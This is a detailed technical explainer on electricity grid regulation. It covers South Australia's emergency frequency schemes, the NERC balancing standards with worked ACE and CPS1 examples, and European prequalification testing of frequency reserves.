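The third stage does the same job as the relay that opened the interconnector in 2016. That relay monitors the ratio of voltage to current, which drops quickly when two areas fall out of step. On 3 March 2017, after several generators tripped, the flow on the interconnector peaked at 960 MW, higher than on the day of the blackout. A relay that measured only the flow could have opened the interconnector and blacked out the state. But the voltage recovered after a brief dip to 88% of normal, and the existing relay correctly left the interconnector closed.

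The first two stages were less reliable. AEMO's *Potential Loss of Multiple Generators in South Australia* (2018) reports that the scheme was ineffective in about 20% of the situations studied because it failed to detect some unstable swings. With every line in service, the scheme could handle the loss of about 500 MW of generation. AEMO could not simply add more customers to the second stage, because disconnecting them could push the voltage too high.

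Its proposed successor, the Wide Area Protection Scheme, uses phasor measurement units, devices that record voltage angles at distant places against a common clock. It is meant to detect dangerous swings earlier, including when some lines are out of service. It also tracks which batteries and customers are available, so it can switch to another battery if it loses contact with one. It then matches the response to the amount of generation lost.

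A second interconnector, Project EnergyConnect, links South Australia to New South Wales and requires a more complicated scheme. PAC World's *Enhancing South Australia’s Grid Resilience Through Synchrophasor Measurements* describes a scheme with two layers. The first has a fixed response for each event on a list of well-defined events. The second adapts its response to real-time measurements to cover events not on the list.

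### Rooftop solar and dynamic arming

If these schemes fail, the state still depends on under-frequency load shedding, which rooftop solar has weakened. Suppose the customers on a feeder, a local distribution line, use 6 MW while their solar panels produce 8 MW. The feeder sends the extra 2 MW to the rest of the grid. If a relay disconnects the feeder, the grid loses that 2 MW and the shortage gets worse.

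Dynamic arming prevents this by disarming the relay whenever power flows out of the feeder. The *Technical Regulator Emergency Standards* (2021), from South Australia's Office of the Technical Regulator, require the relays to check the direction of flow at least once every five minutes. A relay may therefore act on an outdated reading, but a feeder whose flow has only just reversed is usually exporting little power, so disconnecting it does little harm.

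The location of the relays also affects how much load can be shed. AEMO's *Adapting and managing Under Frequency Load Shedding at times of low demand* describes a study in Victoria of dynamic arming on 66 kV circuits, on 22 kV feeders and at individual customers' meters. Suppose a 66 kV circuit supplies three feeders, where two draw 5 MW and 4 MW and the third exports 10 MW. The circuit exports a net 1 MW, so a relay at 66 kV would disconnect nothing. Relays on the feeders could disconnect the first two and shed 9 MW. However, more relays cost more, and any arrangement can shed only the load being drawn at the time.

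During the 2016 blackout, rooftop panels were producing only about 50 MW, and the relays could shed about 1,150 MW of load. By August 2023 the state had 2,300 MW of rooftop and other small solar installations, according to Lindley's AEMO presentation *Operation of the South Australian Power System* (2023). Demand on the grid averaged about 1,500 MW but could fall to about 100 MW. At that level, disconnecting every feeder in the state would relieve a shortage by only 100 MW. Demand has since fallen below zero at times, when local generation exceeded customers' total use. Energy-Storage.news' *Grid security trumps battery storage economics as AEMO directs Torrens Island operations* reports 112 hours of negative demand since the start of 2025.

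ESIG's *Distributed PV Integration*, from an association of energy system engineers, lists two other remedies. One is to connect more customers to the load shedding scheme. The other is to limit imports whenever there is too little load to shed, so that losing the interconnector causes a smaller shortage. Limiting imports costs money every time AEMO does it, whether or not the interconnector fails.

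### Who proposes, decides and builds

South Australia's energy minister had proposed new rules for such schemes, and the AEMC published a consultation paper on the proposal 20 days before the blackout. The final rule took effect on 6 April 2017.

AEMC's *New rules for emergency frequency control schemes* explains that before the 2017 rule, Australia divided failures into two classes. A credible contingency is one that AEMO considers reasonably possible, such as the loss of one generator. AEMO must always be ready for it, by buying reserves and limiting flows, so that no customers lose power. A non-credible contingency, such as the loss of several generators at once, is too unlikely to justify that expense, so the grid relies on load shedding. The 2017 rule added the protected event, a non-credible contingency serious enough that AEMO may spend money on precautions in advance, while still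 relying on some load shedding if the event happens.

AEMC's *National Electricity Amendment (Emergency frequency control schemes) Rule 2017 No. 2* (2017) divides the work as follows:

1. AEMO reviews the risks at least every two years and publishes a draft for comment. It can recommend a new scheme, a protected event or both.
2. Only AEMO can ask the Reliability Panel to declare a protected event. It must submit the options, their costs and an estimate of the electricity that customers would otherwise lose.
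3. The Panel consults the public and weighs the costs against the benefits. If the plan includes a new or modified scheme, the Panel also sets a standard for it, which can cover how fast it acts and how much it disconnects.
4. The network company designs, buys, tests and maintains the scheme, using settings that AEMO determines.

A network company can also build a scheme without a protected event, but it must then show that the investment is worthwhile under the ordinary test for network projects. If the Panel declares a protected event, its decision replaces that test.

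Unlike PRC-012-2, the Australian rule does not require a review of single-component failures. It requires periodic tests but sets no interval for them, and it defines the Panel's targets as the "intended (but not guaranteed)" service. However, PRC-012-2 does not require anyone to decide whether a scheme is worth its cost.

### The destructive wind event

AEMO made the first request for a protected event in November 2018. It covered the loss of several transmission lines or other network equipment, and the resulting loss of generators, when forecasters expected destructive winds (above 140 km/h) in South Australia. The state received about 2.3 warnings of such winds a year.

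AEMO could already reclassify a non-credible contingency as credible in abnormal conditions, but only if it could identify the equipment at risk. Nobody could forecast which lines a storm would hit or which generators would trip. Since the blackout, AEMO had instead used a clause about action plans after major incidents to limit imports over the Heywood interconnector to 250 MW during these warnings. It wanted a firmer basis for the limit, one that others could review.

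The limit leaves room for more power to flow in after generators trip. If the interconnector is carrying 250 MW and the state loses 456 MW of generation, as in 2016, the flow rises to roughly 700 MW. AEMO's studies of the blackout suggested the interconnector could probably have carried 750 MW with healthy voltages.

AEMO put the cost of the limit and an upgrade to the System Integrity Protection Scheme at between 0.7 and 2 million Australian dollars a year, and the benefit at 3.4 to 10.5 million. The Panel had the consultancy GHD check the options and costs (GHD's *Protected Event* (2019)) and approved the plan on 20 June 2019 (AEMC's *Final determination published for AEMO’s request* (2019)). Even the highest cost estimate was below the lowest benefit estimate. But the benefit depends on how often such a blackout would happen, and destructive winds had caused a widespread loss of generation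 only once.

The upgrade was the Wide Area Protection Scheme, which AEMO expected to take about two years. In 2021 Bones reported that the transmission company expected to have it in service by mid-2022. In July 2023, AEMO (2023) still described it as yet to be implemented. For at least four years, therefore, management of the protected event relied on the import limit and the older scheme, which had known weaknesses.

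The event was also narrow, applying only when forecasters expected destructive winds, as AEMO (2023) noted when it asked the Panel to revoke the declaration. It is unclear whether it would have applied on the day of the 2016 blackout. That morning AEMO assessed the risk using a forecast of gusts up to 120 km/h. The forecast later rose to 140 km/h, right at the threshold, and never included tornadoes. AEMO did not revisit its assessment, and the energy regulator's *Black System Event Compliance Report* (AER) found that AEMO had not taken all reasonable steps to stay informed of abnormal conditions.

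The AEMC Reliability Panel's *Revoking the SA protected event* (2023) ended South Australia's protected event from 30 March 2024, shortly before the first stage of Project EnergyConnect was due to start operating. The new interconnector changed how much power the state could safely import, and by then AEMO had a more flexible way to manage the risk.

### Indistinct events

The AEMC provided that more flexible way in a rule it made in March 2022. *Indistinct Events* (AEMC, 2022) lets AEMO reclassify threats that could affect many pieces of equipment unpredictably, such as a severe storm. AEMO no longer has to name the lines or generators at risk. Energy ministers had proposed a separate "protected operations" framework for this, according to the power company AGL (2021), but the AEMC expanded the existing reclassification system instead.

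AEMO can now act as a storm approaches, without asking the Panel. This is much faster than the protected event procedure, in which the Panel took more than seven months to decide, but no independent body approves the cost beforehand. Every six months, AEMO must publish its reasons for each reclassification and assess whether its criteria and precautions worked.

An independent economic decision is useful because a technical review can show that a precaution works without showing that customers should pay for it. A grid operator takes much of the blame for a blackout but does not pay for the precautions, so it has a reason to be too cautious. Publishing the costs and benefits also makes it easier to reconsider a precaution later. The Panel revoked the wind event partly to protect customers from excessive operating costs, according to AEMC's *Reliability Panel publishes final decision*. It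 is worth waiting several months for such a decision on a permanent scheme that costs millions, but this is not practical for a storm due the same afternoon, when a review afterwards is a reasonable substitute.

The AEMC's *General power system risk review* (2021) also replaced the regular review of frequency risks with a broader one, which AEMO has had to carry out every year since 2023. The old review covered only failures that could cause an uncontrolled change in frequency, so it might have missed a voltage problem like the one in Spain and Portugal.

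## Judging automatic generation control by its results

NERC regulates automatic generation control mainly by measuring how well it makes everyday corrections. The BAL standards limit the size and duration of an area's errors but do not prescribe how the software calculates its commands. European rules set similar targets and also prescribe the type of controller.

### From measurements to commands

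Automatic generation control calculates the area control error (ACE) from the frequency and the flows on the tie lines to neighbouring areas. It then divides the correction among the participating plants by giving each a new output target, called a set-point.

NERC's *BAL-005-1* (2015), a draft of the standard on these measurements, gives the version of ACE that NERC uses to judge compliance:

Reporting ACE = (NIA − NIS) − 10B × (FA − FS) − IME

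- NIA is the actual net flow out of the area, in megawatts, and NIS is the scheduled flow.
- FA is the actual frequency and FS is the scheduled frequency, normally 60 Hz.
- B is the frequency bias, the number of megawatts by which the area should respond to a frequency error of 0.1 Hz. It is negative because output should rise when frequency falls.
- The 10 converts B to megawatts per hertz.
- IME corrects for known meter errors.

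Suppose an area with a bias of −100 MW per 0.1 Hz has agreed to export 400 MW but is exporting only 370 MW, while frequency is 0.02 Hz too low. The first term is −30 MW. The second is 1,000 × (−0.02), or −20 MW, so ACE is −50 MW and the area needs to produce 50 MW more.

Without the bias term, the loop would work against the governors. If a neighbour loses a power station and frequency falls by 0.02 Hz, the governors in an area with this bias might add 20 MW, which flows out to the neighbour. A loop that corrected only for exports would then cut generation by 20 MW. With the bias term, the extra 20 MW of exports and the −20 MW for frequency cancel out, so the loop does not change the plants' output and the neighbour has to replace its own lost generation.

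In the west, the formula has one more term, which makes areas gradually correct accumulated time error. Time error is how far a clock that counts the grid's cycles has drifted from the true time.

### The yearly score

The old version of BAL-005, NERC's *Automatic Generation Control* (2005), required each balancing authority to run automatic generation control continuously unless doing so would harm reliability. Its replacement, NERC's *Balancing Authority Control*, which FERC approved in September 2017, dropped this requirement. A balancing authority can use any algorithm, or have dispatchers adjust the plants by hand, if the results are good enough.

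NERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance*, the text of BAL-001-2, defines those results. Its first measure is Control Performance Standard 1, or CPS1:

CPS1 = 100 × (2 − CF)

The compliance factor, CF, is the average of (ACE / −10B) × ΔF over every minute of the last twelve months, divided by the square of a target frequency error. ΔF is the actual frequency minus the scheduled frequency. The area must score at least 100%, so CF must not exceed 1.

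The area above had an ACE of −50 MW and a ΔF of −0.02 Hz. If those are its averages for one minute and the target is 0.018 Hz, the calculation is:

1. ACE / −10B = −50 / 1,000 = −0.05 Hz
2. −0.05 × −0.02 = 0.001
3. CF = 0.001 / 0.018² = 3.09
4. CPS1 = 100 × (2 − 3.09) = −109%

The minute's score is low because the area was short of power when the whole grid was short. If the area had instead produced 50 MW too much, CF would have been −3.09 and the score 509%, because the surplus would have helped the grid. A minute with zero ACE scores 200%, and so does a minute with perfect frequency, however large its ACE.

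If every area keeps its CF at or below the limit of 1, the average squared frequency error of the whole grid cannot exceed the squared target, apart from metering errors. This follows because the exchange errors cancel when every area's ACE is added together, since one area's extra export is another's extra import. The sum is therefore the frequency error multiplied by the bias of the whole grid. This allows each area to be judged separately.

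The four North American grids have different targets. The last column shows the frequencies at three times the target, which matter for a second limit.

| Grid | Target frequency error | Trigger frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.018 Hz | 59.946 and 60.054 Hz |
| Western | 0.0228 Hz | 59.932 and 60.068 Hz |
| Texas | 0.030 Hz | 59.910 and 60.090 Hz |
| Quebec | 0.021 Hz | 59.937 and 60.063 Hz |

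### What the average forgives

A year has 525,600 minutes, so a few bad minutes barely change the yearly score. If an area normally scores 170% (a CF of 0.3), an hour as bad as the minute above would lower its yearly score by 0.03 percentage points.

The average also reacts slowly to a change in the software. If the area installs a new algorithm that performs very badly, with a CF of 5, the area's score for that month is −300%. But the average still includes eleven months under the old algorithm, so the yearly score is 131% and the area passes easily.

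BAL-001-2 therefore has a second measure, the Balancing Authority ACE Limit, which applies minute by minute. When frequency is low, the limit is:

−10B × (FT − FS) × (FT − FS) / (FA − FS)

FT is the lower trigger frequency. For the area in the example, the limit is 1,000 × (−0.054) × (−0.054 / −0.02), or −145.8 MW. An ACE of −50 MW is well within it. The area commits a violation if its ACE stays beyond the limit for more than 30 consecutive minutes.

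The limit tightens as frequency moves further from normal, from −1,458 MW at 0.002 Hz below normal to −54 MW at 0.054 Hz below. It always corresponds to a CF of 9, or a score of −700% for that minute, so both measures use the same information. The yearly score averages the minutes, while the limit flags a long run of very bad ones.

This rule replaced one that ignored frequency. The previous version of NERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance* required an area's average ACE to stay within a fixed bound in 90% of ten-minute periods. An area could fail by producing too much power even when the grid needed the extra. It could also comply despite errors of any size in the other 10% of periods, or nearly two and a half hours a day.

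The new limit also has gaps. NERC grades a violation by how long it lasts, not by the size of the error. An area that exceeds its limit by 1 MW for 76 minutes commits a violation at the highest severity level, while one that exceeds it by 1,000 MW for 30 minutes commits none. An area could also exceed the limit for 30 minutes, return within it for one minute and then exceed it again. If it otherwise scored 170%, it could repeat this cycle for about a month each year, going just over the limit each time, before its yearly score fell below 100%.

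### Checking the measurements

Both measures use the same data as the control loop, so a faulty meter can cause a control error and also keep that error from lowering the score. In an earlier example, an area was exporting 400 MW when its tie-line measurement dropped to zero, and the software raised its plants' output by 300 MW. Suppose this is the area's only tie line, its bias is −100 MW per 0.1 Hz and frequency is 0.02 Hz too high. After the increase, its true ACE is +320 MW, which should score about −1,800%. The computer instead records −380 MW, which scores over 2,500% because a shortage would help lower the frequency.

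BAL-005-1 has several rules to prevent or expose such errors:

- The area must collect its data at least every six seconds.
- Its frequency meters must be accurate to 0.001 Hz, which is 1 MW of ACE in this area, and available 99.95% of the time.
- Its system for calculating ACE must be available 99.5% of the time, which allows about 44 hours of outage a year.
- Operators must be able to see when data are missing or invalid.
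- If the area cannot calculate ACE for more than 30 minutes, it must tell the reliability coordinator within 45 minutes of losing the calculation.
- Neighbouring areas must take their readings of a shared tie line from a common source.

The meter can still fail when both areas use a common source, but their errors will be opposite. If the reading drops to zero, the exporting area calculates a 400 MW shortfall and raises its output, while the importing area calculates a 400 MW surplus and lowers its output. The effect on frequency largely cancels, although the tie line carries more power than it should. To help find the fault, both areas also need an agreed source of hourly energy totals. If the hourly total is 400 megawatt-hours but the six-second readings add up to zero, something is wrong with the readings.

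Continental Europe had a related problem on 10 January 2019, when frequency fell to about 49.8 Hz. ENTSO-E's investigation found that part of the deviation came from a frozen measurement of the flows between Germany and Austria. The rest came from power plants changing output together at 9 pm, when trading schedules change.

BAL-001-2 also has a loophole for bad data. If less than half of a minute's frequency data are valid, the minute does not count towards the limit and the 30-minute clock resets. A brief meter fault would give another 30 minutes to an area that had already been beyond its limit for 29. However, areas must keep their original readings for the current year and the previous three, so an auditor can recalculate the results and look for suspicious gaps.

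### Recovery after a large loss

Two other standards cover sudden disturbances. BAL-002 requires an area that loses a large amount of generation to bring its ACE back to zero within 15 minutes, or back to its earlier value if that was negative. The area must also plan for enough reserve to cover its most severe single loss. The 15-minute deadline fills part of the gap left by the 30-minute limit, but only for events such as a power station tripping or an import failing. It does not apply to an error of the same size caused by the area's own control software.

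BAL-003 measures the response in the first minute after a disturbance. Governors and batteries provide most of this response, before automatic generation control has done much. The standard compares conditions just before the disturbance with those 20 to 52 seconds afterwards and expresses the response in megawatts per 0.1 Hz. An area's result for the year is the median of many events, so it can pass even if it responds poorly to a minority of them. BAL-003 also governs how areas set the frequency bias in the ACE formula.

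Texas has done well on all these measures. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) reports a CPS1 score of 177.2% for 2025, up from 175.5% in 2024. Texas is a single balancing area, so its ACE depends almost entirely on frequency, and the 2025 score corresponds to a typical error of about 0.014 Hz. Texas recovered in time from every large loss. The first-minute response averaged 2,127 MW per 0.1 Hz, more than four times the required 455 MW. Texas RE attributes the improvement to batteries, which stop the fall in frequency sooner than older plants did.

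The batteries raised the response of the whole grid without any change to BAL-003. They fit less easily into Texas's regional standard, BAL-001-TRE-2, which measures how each plant's governor responds. Texas RE is revising that standard, partly to define how batteries should perform (Coyne, 2026, *SAR-013 Public Comment and Ballot Period*). The draft would also let plants not qualified to provide operating reserves not respond to frequency errors of up to 0.036 Hz, if the balancing authority agrees. After a first comment and ballot period in autumn 2025, Texas RE scheduled another vote for 14 to 29 June 2026.

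The national standards are changing more slowly. NERC has not finished its second phase of revisions to BAL-003. In August, Texas RE's *NERC Standards Review Forum (NSRF) Public Meeting Agenda* (2026) listed this phase as low priority with no recent action. NERC proposes to reconsider it under the new process for selecting projects, so work is unlikely to resume before late 2027. In the same month, Coyne's *Standards Update* (2026) listed the standards due to take effect in the coming years, none of them a new version of BAL-001, BAL-002, BAL-003 or BAL-005.

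### Europe's targets and required controller

The EU's guideline on system operation, Regulation 2017/1485, calls the equivalent of ACE the frequency restoration control error. Under Article 128, grid operators in continental Europe and the Nordic countries agree on two ranges of this error for each control block, which is one or more areas that share responsibility for balancing. Over a year, the block's average error must fall outside the narrower range in less than 30% of 15-minute periods, and outside the wider range in less than 5%, or 438 hours.

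Under these European targets, every error counts the same, whether it helps or harms the frequency. An area that exports too much during a shortage can therefore use up its allowance in Europe while improving its score in North America. The European ranges grow with the square root of a block's reserve obligation, so a block with four times the obligation gets ranges only twice as wide. Square-root scaling makes sense if most errors are random, because the errors of many customers partly cancel. NERC's limit instead grows in direct proportion to the bias.

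Article 152 sets a rule for very large errors that is similar to NERC's 30-minute limit. The threshold is a quarter of the largest loss the grid must withstand. In continental Europe that loss is 3,000 MW, so the threshold is 750 MW. If a block's error stays above the threshold for more than 30 minutes and its operators do not expect other measures to reduce it enough, they must order plants or customers to change their output or consumption.

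Article 145 then requires the controller in continental Europe and the Nordic countries to have proportional-integral behaviour, meaning that its command combines a share of the present error with a share of the accumulated error. Suppose the area is 50 MW short and the proportional share is 0.3. The controller immediately raises its command by 15 MW. If the integral part uses a time constant of 100 seconds, it adds half a megawatt for every second that the 50 MW shortage lasts, or another 30 MW after one minute. The integral part prevents a small permanent error.

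The integral part can also cause trouble when the plants have no more power available. If the 50 MW shortage lasts another ten minutes, the integral part raises the requested output by a further 300 MW, which the plants cannot supply. When demand falls and the shortage ends, the controller keeps requesting extra power until it has worked off the accumulated total, which pushes the area into surplus. Article 145 requires the algorithm to prevent this, and also requires special operating modes for alerts and emergencies.

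A reviewer can check these features before the controller runs, without waiting a year for results. But the requirement also excludes any other type of controller, even one that would perform better. And it would not have prevented the frozen measurement in 2019, because a correctly designed controller still acts on a wrong input.

### What good results can hide

An area can meet both CPS1 and NERC's ACE limit while drawing unscheduled power from its neighbours, as long as they keep frequency close to normal. If it draws 300 MW more than scheduled while others produce 300 MW too much, frequency is exactly normal, the ACE limit does not apply and the area's CPS1 score is 200% every minute. The unscheduled power still flows over the lines between them and may overload one, which neither standard measures.

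Relying on neighbours to cover a power shortfall has caused problems in Europe. ENTSO-E found that a shortfall of 113 gigawatt-hours between mid-January and early March 2018 originated in Serbia and Kosovo, during a dispute between them over balancing. The shortfall averaged less than 100 MW, which is tiny for a grid that size, but it lowered the average frequency to 49.996 Hz and made clocks that keep time by it almost six minutes slow. Measurements identified the source, but the shortfall continued for weeks because the other operators could not simply order the two sides to fix it.

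The score also does not measure the cost of control. Suppose two areas have the same ACE every minute, but one achieves it by moving a generator alternately up and down by 5 MW each minute, all day. That generator travels 7,200 MW a day, which adds wear and uses more fuel. FERC's Order No. 755 of 2011 addressed part of this by requiring organised markets to pay plants for how much they move, but unnecessary movement still does not count against the area's score.

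A measure can also reward the wrong behaviour when nobody is cheating. PJM used to send batteries a fast signal that averaged zero over short periods, so that they would not run out of charge. In a long shortage, following the signal could mean charging while the grid still needed the batteries' power. Batteries that followed it earned good performance scores even when they made the shortage worse. PJM changed the signal in January 2017.

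Rare failures are the hardest problem for regulation based on results. If a software fault appears on average once every five years, a given year's record has about an 82% chance of showing no sign of it. Good results may also come from dispatchers correcting the software's mistakes by hand, since CPS1 measures the performance of the area as a whole.

The case for judging automatic generation control by its results is strong for everyday balancing. The evidence comes from the real grid rather than a model, and it accumulates every minute. A regulator does not need to understand the algorithm, and an owner can improve it without waiting for a new rule. But the evidence comes only after customers have depended on the controller, and it covers only the conditions that have occurred. A regulator who needs to know how the controller will handle a failed meter or a sudden grid separation has to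 test those cases directly, as reviewers do for a remedial action scheme.

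## Testing providers of frequency reserves in Europe

European grid operators buy most of the fast responses that keep frequency steady from the owners of power plants and batteries. Before an owner may sell a response, the operator must approve the equipment, usually after a test. This procedure, called prequalification, covers two automatic products. Frequency containment reserve is the fast local response of governors and batteries, and automatic frequency restoration reserve is the slower response to set-points from the operator's central controller.

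Suppose a company has a battery that can charge or discharge at up to 13.4 MW and store 20 MWh, and wants to sell 10 MW of frequency containment reserve.

### The application

Regulation 2017/1485 sets the timetable in its *Article 155 FCR prequalification process*. The grid operator has eight weeks to confirm that the application is complete. If something is missing, the company has four weeks to supply it or the application lapses. The operator then has three months to decide, so an application complete from the start takes at most about five months.

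The operator must reassess the battery at least every five years, and also whenever the equipment or the requirements change or the owner modernises the equipment that activates the reserve.

Each group of operators writes its own tests. The most detailed are in ENTSO-E's *Technical Requirements for Frequency Containment Reserve Provision in the Nordic Synchronous Area* (2025), which took effect in September 2023. A prospective provider runs these tests itself before it applies, and the results must be less than a year old. It also gives the operator a technical description of the controller and its settings.

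### Injecting a false frequency

During a test, the battery stays connected to the grid, but a signal generator replaces its frequency measurement, so the battery responds to a simulated emergency.

The Nordic operators buy one kind of containment reserve for normal variations between 49.9 and 50.1 Hz, and another for disturbances beyond that range. The table shows the main tests for a provider selling 10 MW of each.

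| Injected frequency | Required response |
|---|---|
| Normal reserve: step from 50.0 to 49.9 Hz, held for at least 5 minutes | Output settles 9.5 to 12 MW higher |
| Normal reserve: step to 50.1 Hz, held for at least 5 minutes | Output settles 9.5 to 12 MW lower than at 50.0 Hz |
| Disturbance reserve: fall from 49.9 to 49.5 Hz, held for at least 5 minutes | Output settles 9.5 to 12 MW higher |
| Disturbance reserve: fall from 49.9 to 49.0 Hz in about 4 seconds | After 7.5 seconds, at least 8.6 MW of extra output and 32 megawatt-seconds of extra energy |
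| Disturbance reserve: brief dip to 49.45 Hz and back to 49.9 Hz | No more than 25 megawatt-seconds of excess energy as frequency recovers |

The energy condition in the fourth test screens out providers that start late. A battery that raises its output in a straight line to 8.6 MW over 7.5 seconds delivers 32.25 megawatt-seconds and just passes, while one that does nothing for four seconds and then jumps to 8.6 MW delivers 30.1 megawatt-seconds and fails. The last test screens out providers that keep supplying extra power after it is no longer needed, which could raise frequency too high.

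A provider that delivers too little can often still qualify for a smaller amount. If the battery settles at only 9.12 MW in the first test, the company can sell 9.6 MW, because 9.12 is 95% of 9.6. For normal reserve, the reduction may not exceed 10%.

The company records the battery's output and the injected frequency at least five times a second for normal reserve and ten times a second for disturbance reserve. It repeats many of the tests at the highest and lowest output at which it will sell reserve, and at the battery's strongest and weakest response settings. The output level makes no difference for most batteries, so the operator can agree to tests at just one level. The company also submits an hour of data from normal operation.

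Providers in continental Europe have more time. Article 154 requires them to activate half of their containment reserve within 15 seconds of a 0.2 Hz deviation and all of it within 30 seconds.

### Testing for stability

A reserve can deliver the right amount of power and still make frequency unstable if it responds late. Suppose frequency rises and falls every 25 seconds. Extra power helps while frequency is low, but if it arrives half a cycle late, frequency is already high and the extra power makes the next swing bigger.

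The Nordic requirements therefore include a second kind of test. The signal generator moves the injected frequency up and down by 0.1 Hz in a smooth wave. It runs several cycles at each of up to ten periods between 10 and 300 seconds. For each period, the operators' software measures how far the response lags behind the frequency and how large the response is, as a fraction of what the provider would deliver if the deviation lasted.

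The software combines these two numbers with a model of the Nordic grid at a time when little energy is stored in spinning machines. The model assumes that units identical to the one on test supply the entire reserve. The software then calculates how a swing in frequency returns after passing once through the reserve and the grid. If the swing returns at its original size, plotted as 1, with a lag of 180 degrees, or half a cycle, it keeps itself going. On a graph of size and lag, every result must stay at least 0.43 away from the point where this happens, apart from a small tolerance.

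Suppose a hydroelectric unit sells 10 MW of normal reserve. When the injected frequency swings up and down every 25 seconds, the unit's output swings by 2.5 MW either way and lags the frequency by 5 seconds.

1. The unit's response has a size of 2.5 / 10 = 0.25 and a lag of 5/25 of a cycle, or 72 degrees.
2. At this period, the grid model has a size of 4.89 and a lag of 79 degrees.
3. Multiplying the sizes and adding the lags gives 1.22 and 151 degrees, which is 29 degrees short of 180.
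4. The distance from the danger point is √(1.22² + 1² − 2 × 1.22 × cos 29°), or about 0.6.

The unit passes at this period. If it lagged by 6 seconds instead of 5, the distance would be about 0.35 and the unit would fail. The software also joins the results for all periods into a curve and checks that the curve passes the danger point on the safe side.

Some units cannot be both fast enough for a disturbance and stable enough for the stability test. ENTSO-E lets them switch to a faster mode for up to 10 seconds after a disturbance. If that mode would fail the stability test, they must then block it for at least five minutes. The provider has to document both modes and show during the test that the unit switches between them correctly.

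### Batteries that run out of energy

A hydroelectric unit can usually sustain its response for hours, but a battery may run out of energy or fill up. ENTSO-E has rules for batteries that could not sustain a full response for two hours. To sell 10 MW of normal reserve, the battery needs an hour of energy in each direction, or 20 MWh in total. It also needs 3.4 MW of extra power so that it can recharge while still responding to frequency, which is why the company chose a 13.4 MW battery.

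When frequency is within the normal range, the battery must start recharging if it is less than 25% full, and it stops at about 48%. If frequency leaves the normal range, recharging must stop because it would worsen the shortage. If the charge falls to about 4%, enough for five minutes, the battery must fade out its response, and the operator no longer counts it as available. The same rules apply in reverse when the battery is nearly full. To test these rules, the company spends about three hours injecting frequencies that nearly fill the battery and then nearly empty it.

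Continental Europe has not settled how long a battery must be able to sustain full output once the grid enters an alert state, which a long frequency deviation can trigger. Article 156 allows a minimum of between 15 and 30 minutes, and in July 2026 the national regulators asked ACER to choose the figure (ACER, 2026). A 10 MW provider would have to keep 2.5 MWh ready for a 15-minute minimum, or 5 MWh for a 30-minute one.

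### Pools of small units

An aggregator can combine home batteries, electric cars or factory equipment and sell their joint response. The pool as a whole has to pass the test, even if its members could not pass individually. According to ACER's *Prequalification processes for the provision of balancing services*, German operators at the end of 2021 checked individual units, groups of units and the provider's whole portfolio. Each unit and each group had to ramp its output up and down in a standard pattern, but units under 100 kW were generally exempt from the individual test.

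Pools change constantly as customers join and leave, and a full test every time would be impractical. National rules in 2021 differed on how much change should trigger a new one:

- France required a new test if more than 10% of the units changed.
- Denmark required one if the aggregator added more than 3 MW of containment reserve or 10 MW of restoration reserve.
- Romania required one if the control loops changed, or if untested power exceeded 10% of the provider's total.

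The Nordic rules let an aggregator qualify a type of unit instead of testing each unit. All units of the type must be practically identical and supply no more than 100 kW each. The aggregator can then add capacity without new tests, up to 25% of the original amount or 1 MW, whichever is higher, with a maximum of 3 MW. A 2 MW pool of 5 kW home batteries could add 200 more batteries. A 20 MW pool could add 600, because the 3 MW cap applies.

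Identical units share the same software, so a faulty update could disable all of them at once. ENTSO-E limits the damage by requiring that no single failure can disable more than 70 MW of reserve in each direction. If a pool of units depends on a central computer, that computer must be available 99.95% of the time, or all but about four hours a year. The pool generally also needs a backup, such as local control in each unit.

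ACER argues that the procedures keep small providers out of the market and suggests checking some providers during delivery instead. In 2021, operators in France, Estonia and Norway already did this for manually activated reserves, checking a provider's capability the first time they called on it. This makes sense for a small pool selling a slow product. It would be riskier for disturbance reserve, because the first full activation may come in a real emergency.

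### Automatic frequency restoration reserve

If the company also wants to sell restoration reserve, it applies under Article 159, which has the same deadlines and five-year interval. The test signal is a set-point from the operator instead of a false frequency, so the test also covers the communication link. Article 158 requires the battery to start responding within 30 seconds. If the operator requests 10 MW within five minutes, a battery that starts after 40 seconds fails even if it reaches 10 MW in four minutes.

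Some operators also disconnect communication lines one by one to check that the backups take over, or have a provider deliver several reserves at once.

A solar plant's response is harder to measure because its output changes with the weather. If a plant raises its output by 5 MW as a cloud passes, the operator needs to know how much of the increase was reserve. Danish operators therefore test the quality of forecasts for wind and solar plants. The first German solar plant to qualify for this reserve used AI-supported forecasting models, according to PV Tech's *German PV plant becomes first prequalified to provide secondary control power*.

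Restoration reserve may soon have common rules. In December 2025, Europe's grid operators submitted a joint proposal to harmonise and simplify prequalification for units and groups (All TSOs, 2025). The proposal also covers units that move from one provider to another. ACER consulted on the changes in 2026.

### After approval

Nordic providers must log each unit's output and the grid frequency every second and keep the data for at least 14 days. They must supply data within five working days of an operator's request. If the data show that a pool is performing worse than in its original tests, the operator can demand a new prequalification early. But 14 days is short compared with the current year plus three that North American balancing authorities keep, and the evidence of a poor response may be gone if nobody notices it within two weeks.

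The five-year reassessment can require less testing than the initial assessment. If nothing relevant has changed, a Nordic provider repeats the tests of size and speed but not the stability test, so a unit can go nearly ten years between stability tests. In Denmark, a provider can pass the reassessment with data from a real activation in the market, according to Energinet's *Prequalification of units and aggregated portfolios*.

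ACER found that 15 EU countries penalised providers that failed to deliver balancing energy, usually in proportion to the shortfall, while six had no penalty. The survey did not cover penalties for containment reserve. ACER also gives no figures for how often approved providers fall short, so it is hard to judge how well passing the test predicts later performance.

### Conditions the tests do not cover

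A response test shows that the tested unit, with its settings on the day, delivers enough power at the right speed when frequency follows a known pattern. Like the North American balancing scores, the test relies on measurements rather than on a model or the controller's code, so it is strong evidence of how the unit responds to ordinary frequency deviations.

The tests are weaker evidence of how a battery will behave in unusual conditions. They simulate only the frequency signal, while the voltage still comes from the real grid and is usually within its normal range. A battery with a badly set overvoltage relay could therefore pass every frequency test and still disconnect in an event like the Iberian blackout.

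Interactions with other controllers also get limited attention. The Nordic tests check that normal and disturbance reserves work together, but the company must switch off restoration reserve while it tests containment reserve. The stability calculation also assumes that identical units supply the whole reserve, although the real grid has a mixture. Suppose one type of unit gives a result of 1.12 with a lag of 153 degrees, and another gives 0.5 with a lag of 180 degrees. Both pass, because each result is 0.5 away from the danger point. If each type supplies half the reserve, the combined result is only 0.35 away.

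The tests are also predictable. Grid frequency never follows a perfectly smooth 25-second wave for several minutes, so a controller could be programmed to detect the test and respond differently, as some diesel cars did in emissions tests. The hour of data from normal operation makes this harder to hide, but that hour may not include a disturbance.

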